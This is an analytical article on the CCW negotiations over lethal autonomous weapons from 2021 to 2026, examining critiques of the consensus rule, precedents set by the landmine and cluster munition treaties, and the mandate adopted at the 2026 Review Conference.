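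Palestine, Panama and Sierra Leone expressed profound disappointment. Palestine argued that postponing action was not neutral, because it gave developers time to keep working before any rules existed. Palestine and Sierra Leone expected the global south to suffer most, since armies were most likely to test and use the weapons there. Panama said states could show the CCW was the right forum only through genuine political will, and warned against exploiting it for geopolitical tactics or to keep up appearances. Acheson's editorial is the main source for these remarks.

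Most of those who disliked the text still said they would join a consensus, in a spirit of flexibility and compromise. Some were frustrated at having to accept it as the best option everyone might agree on. Any of them could have objected, but doing so would not have produced a stronger mandate and might have left the GGE with none. Governments that saw no need for new rules had less to lose from a breakdown, so the threat of one mainly put pressure on supporters of a treaty. A few delegations also hoped to do useful work under the broad wording or to get a better mandate next time.

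The United States defended the outcome, saying that disappointment was not the same as failure and that multilateralism meant continuing to work until states reached consensus. Acheson replied that the majority had capitulated rather than compromised.

### Ten days for 2022

The parties still had to decide how long the GGE would meet in 2022. It had met for 20 days in 2021, and most delegations wanted 15 or 20 days, but Russia insisted on a maximum of ten. *Blatant Abuse of Consensus by Russia*, Acheson's article of 22 December, describes the argument on the conference's final day. The United States asked for two extra days, for reasons that Russia called "artificial". Spain said that if every delegation but one could accept more time, consensus should mean following the rest of the room. Russia repeated that its position had not changed, a phrase Acheson also used as the title of the editorial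 in no. 13. The other delegations then accepted ten days.

The United States and Russia disagreed openly about the time, although both had resisted a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Acheson noticed that other delegations unenthusiastic about the conference's proposals kept quiet that day, "perhaps allowing Russia to do the dirty work".

The next meetings were held on 7–11 March and 25–29 July, according to the UN's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022). The March session included International Women's Day. Russia had complained that meeting that day would make it difficult to fulfil the request for more participation by its "cherished women", a remark Acheson calls misogynist.

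In the closing statements, Switzerland spoke for 16 states, including Belgium, whose ambassador had chaired the GGE, that criticised the use of the veto. Bruun's footnote places this statement at the GGE's last meeting on 8 December, but Boulanin and Reaching Critical Will both date it to 17 December. The link in Bruun's footnote also leads to a file with the later date.

The parties had decided that the GGE's work was "to continue, to strengthen the Convention". Austria said at the close that the CCW "does not emerge stronger out of this Review Conference". Stop Killer Robots' *Historic opportunity to regulate killer robots fails* counted 68 states in favour of a legal instrument and called a process outside the CCW likely. Brazil, Chile and Mexico said jointly that they were willing to consider such a process.

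## The criticism of consensus and its record since 2021

By the end of 2021 the treaty's supporters had to decide whether to keep working in a forum where one state could stop them. Acheson had been attacking the decision rule since September. The argument is spread over several editorials, mainly nos. 5 and 12, and amounts to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Any party to the CCW can block a decision, and some parties do so routinely.
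2. The parties can therefore agree only on what the most reluctant state will accept.
3. When the majority settles for such a text, it gets no real compromise, because the reluctant states give up very little and go on developing the weapons.
4. States have made effective treaties in forums where no single state could block them.

The majority should therefore find a way round the veto, most likely by negotiating somewhere else.

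### The argument in the editorials

Acheson (2021) wrote in *CCW struggles* that most parties at the preparatory committee of 6–8 September wanted to strengthen the protocol on incendiary weapons, write new rules on autonomous weapons, and deal with the harm done by anti-vehicle and similar mines. A few states objected to each proposal. Russia objected to all three, but its partners changed. Pakistan joined it in defending the mines as legitimate weapons when armies use them responsibly. The United States, Israel, India, Australia and South Korea were among those calling rules on autonomous weapons premature.

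Acheson called this "consensus-as-veto" and wrote of a tyranny of the minority. But the minority varied by subject. Pakistan later joined the majority calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons, though it relied on the veto on another subject. Other parties probably also value the rule because they may need it someday, which would help to explain why it has lasted.

According to the September editorial, states could start a stand-alone process, go to the UN General Assembly, or press ahead inside the CCW despite the objections, if necessary by changing the rules of procedure or "subverting them in creative ways". In December, when states were considering a weak draft mandate, Acheson leaned more clearly towards leaving the CCW, complaining that many parties treated it as "an end in itself" and arguing that supporters of a treaty should look for guidance to the agreements on landmines,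 cluster munitions and nuclear weapons.

Russia first rewrote Panama's paragraph on women's participation and then asked to delete it, which is a small example of the same problem. According to Acheson, the paragraph would have been the first reference to gender in a CCW outcome document. No weapon was at stake, so military necessity cannot explain the objection. Panama accepted the rewrite, but this did not secure the paragraph, because a state can still object to wording it asked for.

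Acheson concluded more broadly from this that the deadlock was rooted in a patriarchal idea of power and that more diverse participants could help break it. The episode only weakly supports this conclusion. More diverse delegations might well make better proposals, but Russia could have blocked those too. To break the deadlock, the change would have to reach the governments that block proposals.

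### Three replies

The United States replied that states should keep working until they agree. Acheson thought this ignored how a few governments wore the others down, which the editorial called "bullying". The American claim is hard to refute at any one meeting, because the next might succeed, so it has to be judged over several years.

Richard Moyes saw little point in complaining about procedure and cared more about building a collective voice for a treaty. On this view, even a failed session is useful, because states find partners, improve their proposals and put their positions on record. Acheson also valued the majority that had formed in 2021, so the two disagreed mainly about how much the consensus rule mattered.

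Other defenders of the CCW point to its membership. A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the CCW includes Russia, the United States, China, India and Israel. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records several versions of this argument. The United Kingdom called the CCW uniquely suited to the subject. Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, who had chaired the GGE since 2024, said it let states with different security outlooks, technology and legal approaches deal with one another directly. Russia thought discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive. Russia has an obvious reason to prefer a forum where it has a veto, but Austria, one of the sharpest critics of the 2021 outcome, was still asking for a CCW protocol.

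### Landmines and cluster munitions

Both conventional weapons treaties that Acheson held up as models followed disappointments in the CCW. In 1996 the CCW's parties tightened their rules on landmines but did not ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and they signed the Mine Ban Treaty in 1997. Ten years later Norway did much the same for cluster munitions, after a CCW Review Conference had failed to agree to negotiate on them. This led to the Convention on Cluster Munitions of 2008.

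The Mine Ban Treaty has about 160 parties, more than the CCW's 128, and the cluster munitions convention has about 110. The United States, Russia, China, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Korea have stayed out of both bans. The bans still had some effect in countries that did not join. The United States has not used anti-personnel mines on a large scale since 1991, and the American manufacturer Textron stopped making cluster munitions in 2016.

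The war in Ukraine has been a much harder test. Russia has used antipersonnel mines and cluster munitions extensively there, and the United States has supplied both to Ukraine. Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025. Between December 2025 and February 2026 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, all neighbours of Russia, left the Mine Ban Treaty. They had given up a weapon that Russia kept, and people who want the major powers included in negotiations warn of this danger. Other parties have continued their work, and Fruet (2026), in *Key Developments in Humanitarian Disarmament*, reports on a meeting about cluster munitions in Laos in 2026.

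But Russia's membership of the CCW's amended landmine protocol did not protect Ukraine from mines either. The protocol has rules on marking minefields and protecting civilians, yet large parts of the country were still mined. So the withdrawals are evidence against treaties that leave out a threatening neighbour, but not evidence for the CCW.

In 2011 there was also an attempt to bring the producers back, through a CCW protocol that would have banned older types of cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and other holders of the weapons supported it. About 50 states objected, mostly because it would have given legal cover to weapons they had already prohibited, and it failed. In this case the consensus rule protected the stricter standard. The outcome of a negotiation without votes therefore depends on which side would lose less if the talks failed. On cluster munitions that was the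 humanitarian side, because it already had a treaty. This is perhaps the best argument for negotiating elsewhere first, although it also means that the producers remain under no new obligation.

Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to stigmatise than landmines, which are recognisable objects. Autonomy is often a matter of software, so an observer may not be able to tell whether a person or a program chose the target.

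### From measures to elements, 2022–2025

The GGE spent 2022 hearing proposals. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists them, and they range from a legally binding instrument to no further legal measures. The group recommended that its work continue. This was roughly the protracted discussion Austria had warned of in December 2021.

In November 2023 the parties gave the group a more specific task. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), it was to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". So the group could draft the contents of a treaty while its members still disagreed about whether they wanted one. In den Bosch put forward a "rolling text", a draft that he revised as the talks went on.

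Meanwhile the General Assembly, which decides by vote, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 and asked the Secretary-General to collect views. His report of August 2024 repeated an earlier call for a treaty by 2026. A second resolution led to informal consultations in New York on 12 and 13 May 2025, which were open to states outside the CCW. In *It's Time to Write the Rules on AWS Before Algorithms Write Them* (2025), Acheson judged that the consultations had widened the discussion and brought in governments that had been absent, as intended. But the consultations were not negotiations, and the CCW remained the only place where states were working through a draft.

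### Varella's editorials of 2025 and 2026

Varella covered the second half of the group's new mandate in a series of signed pieces. On 24 February, Varella (2025) wrote in *Time to Safeguard Humanity from Automated Harm* that Russia was refusing to confirm the rules of procedure unless the group restricted non-governmental organisations. Varella took this as evidence of "the challenges of consensus-based bodies when states act in bad faith", and also complained in the editorial that the group was spending too much time rewording existing law and too little on prohibitions and regulations.

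Two weeks later the tone was warmer. Varella reported in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice* (2025) that the March session "felt a bit more hopeful" than earlier ones. Delegations had to give reasons for their positions and respond to one another, and on the Thursday they had one of their most detailed debates on human control in years. They came away with a better understanding of why they disagreed, though the disagreements remained.

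Varella had reservations even about this session, because many of the arguments dated from the group's first years. Some states wanted to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets autonomously, not those that perform just one or two of these steps. Some also insisted on the word "lethal". Singapore suggested limiting the term to weapons "designed to kill", and Russia said it did not cover damage to objects. Varella warned that combining the two restrictions would leave perhaps most autonomous weapons unregulated. The session is fair evidence for the American view that continued talks are worth having, but a clearer understanding of the disagreements is a modest result after more than ten years of work.

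The most direct criticism of consensus came in Varella's editorial *To Live Long and Prosper, We Must Ban Autonomous Weapons* (7 May 2025). She wrote that some states interpreted the rule as a "veto power" and used it to stall on procedure, object to observers, threaten to block reports, and try to keep human rights law and ethics out of the talks. She named Russia, Israel, India, Australia, South Korea and the United States, the same six states that Acheson had named in September 2021.

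By November the annual meeting of the parties had been cut from three days to one, and it lasted 31 minutes. Varella (2025), in *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties*, thought it unsurprising that nobody seemed to want to preside over the next Review Conference, given how some states had behaved at earlier meetings. But the report also has good news for the treaty's supporters. In September Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. Varella lists 44 states that endorsed the statement when it became a working paper, including France and Germany, which in 2021 had both wanted a political outcome without new legal obligations. The statement refers only to "an instrument", so endorsing it did not commit them to a treaty, but it was still a considerable move from their 2021 position, made within the CCW.

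The number rose above 70 during the March 2026 session, after a group of African states joined. In *The Final Stretch Before the Finishing Line* (2026), Varella asked delegations to open negotiations at the Review Conference that November. The editorial quotes Belgium's warning against a "consensus spree" in which states delete paragraph after paragraph to reach agreement. It also reports that the United States wanted to replace "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Varella connected this with the US government's dispute with Anthropic, an AI company that had refused to let the military use its model in fully autonomous weapons, and argued that international law, rather than companies, should set such limits.

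Varella's diagnosis is close to Acheson's. Both divide the states into a majority and a few militarised governments, and both blame the use of consensus as a veto. They differ more on the remedy. In December 2021, Acheson told the majority to take guidance from treaties made outside the CCW. Varella does not ask states to leave the CCW in any of these five editorials. She treats the General Assembly and the regional conferences as places to build support and raise subjects that the GGE neglects.

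Timing probably explains some of this difference. Acheson had also asked for a CCW negotiating mandate before the parties failed to adopt one, and was similarly hopeful in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (2026). Varella's latest known editorial on the talks dates from March 2026, eight months before the Review Conference, so it does not show how Varella judged the result.

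### The report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Human Rights Watch reports that the session ended in the early hours of 5 September. In den Bosch called the result monumental. The agreed elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirm that IHL applies, require control and human judgement in the weapons' use, and cover risk reduction and accountability. The group could not agree on any such conclusions in 2021, so defenders of consensus could cite the 2026 report as a real achievement.

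Austria told the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had demanded last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been lost. According to a United Nations transcript of the GGE's final meeting, Turkey said that the references to control and judgement created no standards beyond existing law and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. The report recommended only that the Review Conference endorse the elements, again without prejudging their legal nature, and decide by consensus what the group should do next. Human Rights Watch regretted that the text did not reflect all the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

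### The Seventh Review Conference

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee on autonomous weapons, circulated a draft mandate on 23 October. Løvold reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) that the draft mandate provided for 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a finished draft protocol by the end of the talks. Seven states from different regions had wanted to finish a year earlier.

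The conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By the middle of the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters of a binding treaty in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, up from 68 in December 2021. Moyes was right that a collective voice could grow in the CCW, but growth gave the majority no more power over the text.

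The delegations negotiated behind closed doors. The most detailed account is Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, which is openly critical of the outcome and partly relies on what delegates said in the corridors. The main versions of the mandate were these:

| When | What the group would do |
|---|---|
| 23 October | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft ready by 2028 |
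| Thursday 19 November, evening | The same, but with "negotiate" and "protocol" in dispute |
| Friday, afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to specify and codify existing law |
| Friday night | Work on an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

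The parties adopted the last version. Russia had reportedly refused both the word "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and its head of delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and Israel weakened the text, and that the parties left open whether any future measures would be binding.

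This is almost exactly what Acheson's second premise predicts. The majority gave way several times in one night, and the drafting stopped when Russia had nothing left to object to. The text Russia rejected at two in the morning was also close to the mandate to "negotiate an instrument" that Ambassador Pecsteen had proposed in November 2021.

The Swiss foreign ministry saw the result differently. In a statement reproduced in Ziegler (2026), *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, it called the mandate "a significant step forward" and said that the parties had agreed to begin drafting an instrument. A Swiss ambassador, Julien Thöni, had presided, so the ministry had reason to be pleased. Still, the record partly supports its view. The group's task was to elaborate "possible measures" in 2021, to formulate "elements of an instrument" in 2023, and now to elaborate the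 instrument itself. This time the group also has an agreed text to start from. This gives some support to the American claim that states make progress by continuing to talk, though each change in the mandate took two or three years. Any party can still refuse to adopt what the group drafts, or accept it only as a non-binding document.

Acheson's conclusion is harder to assess, because nobody has yet tried to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons outside the CCW. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) was still advising states to seek a CCW protocol, while reminding them that they had a procedural option if consensus failed. States did not use that option in November. Løvold thinks governments that are serious about legal rules will now have to work outside the CCW, and they may have enough support to do so, since 163 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject on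 29 October. But voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty does, and some of the 163 would probably hesitate to join negotiations without Russia and the United States.
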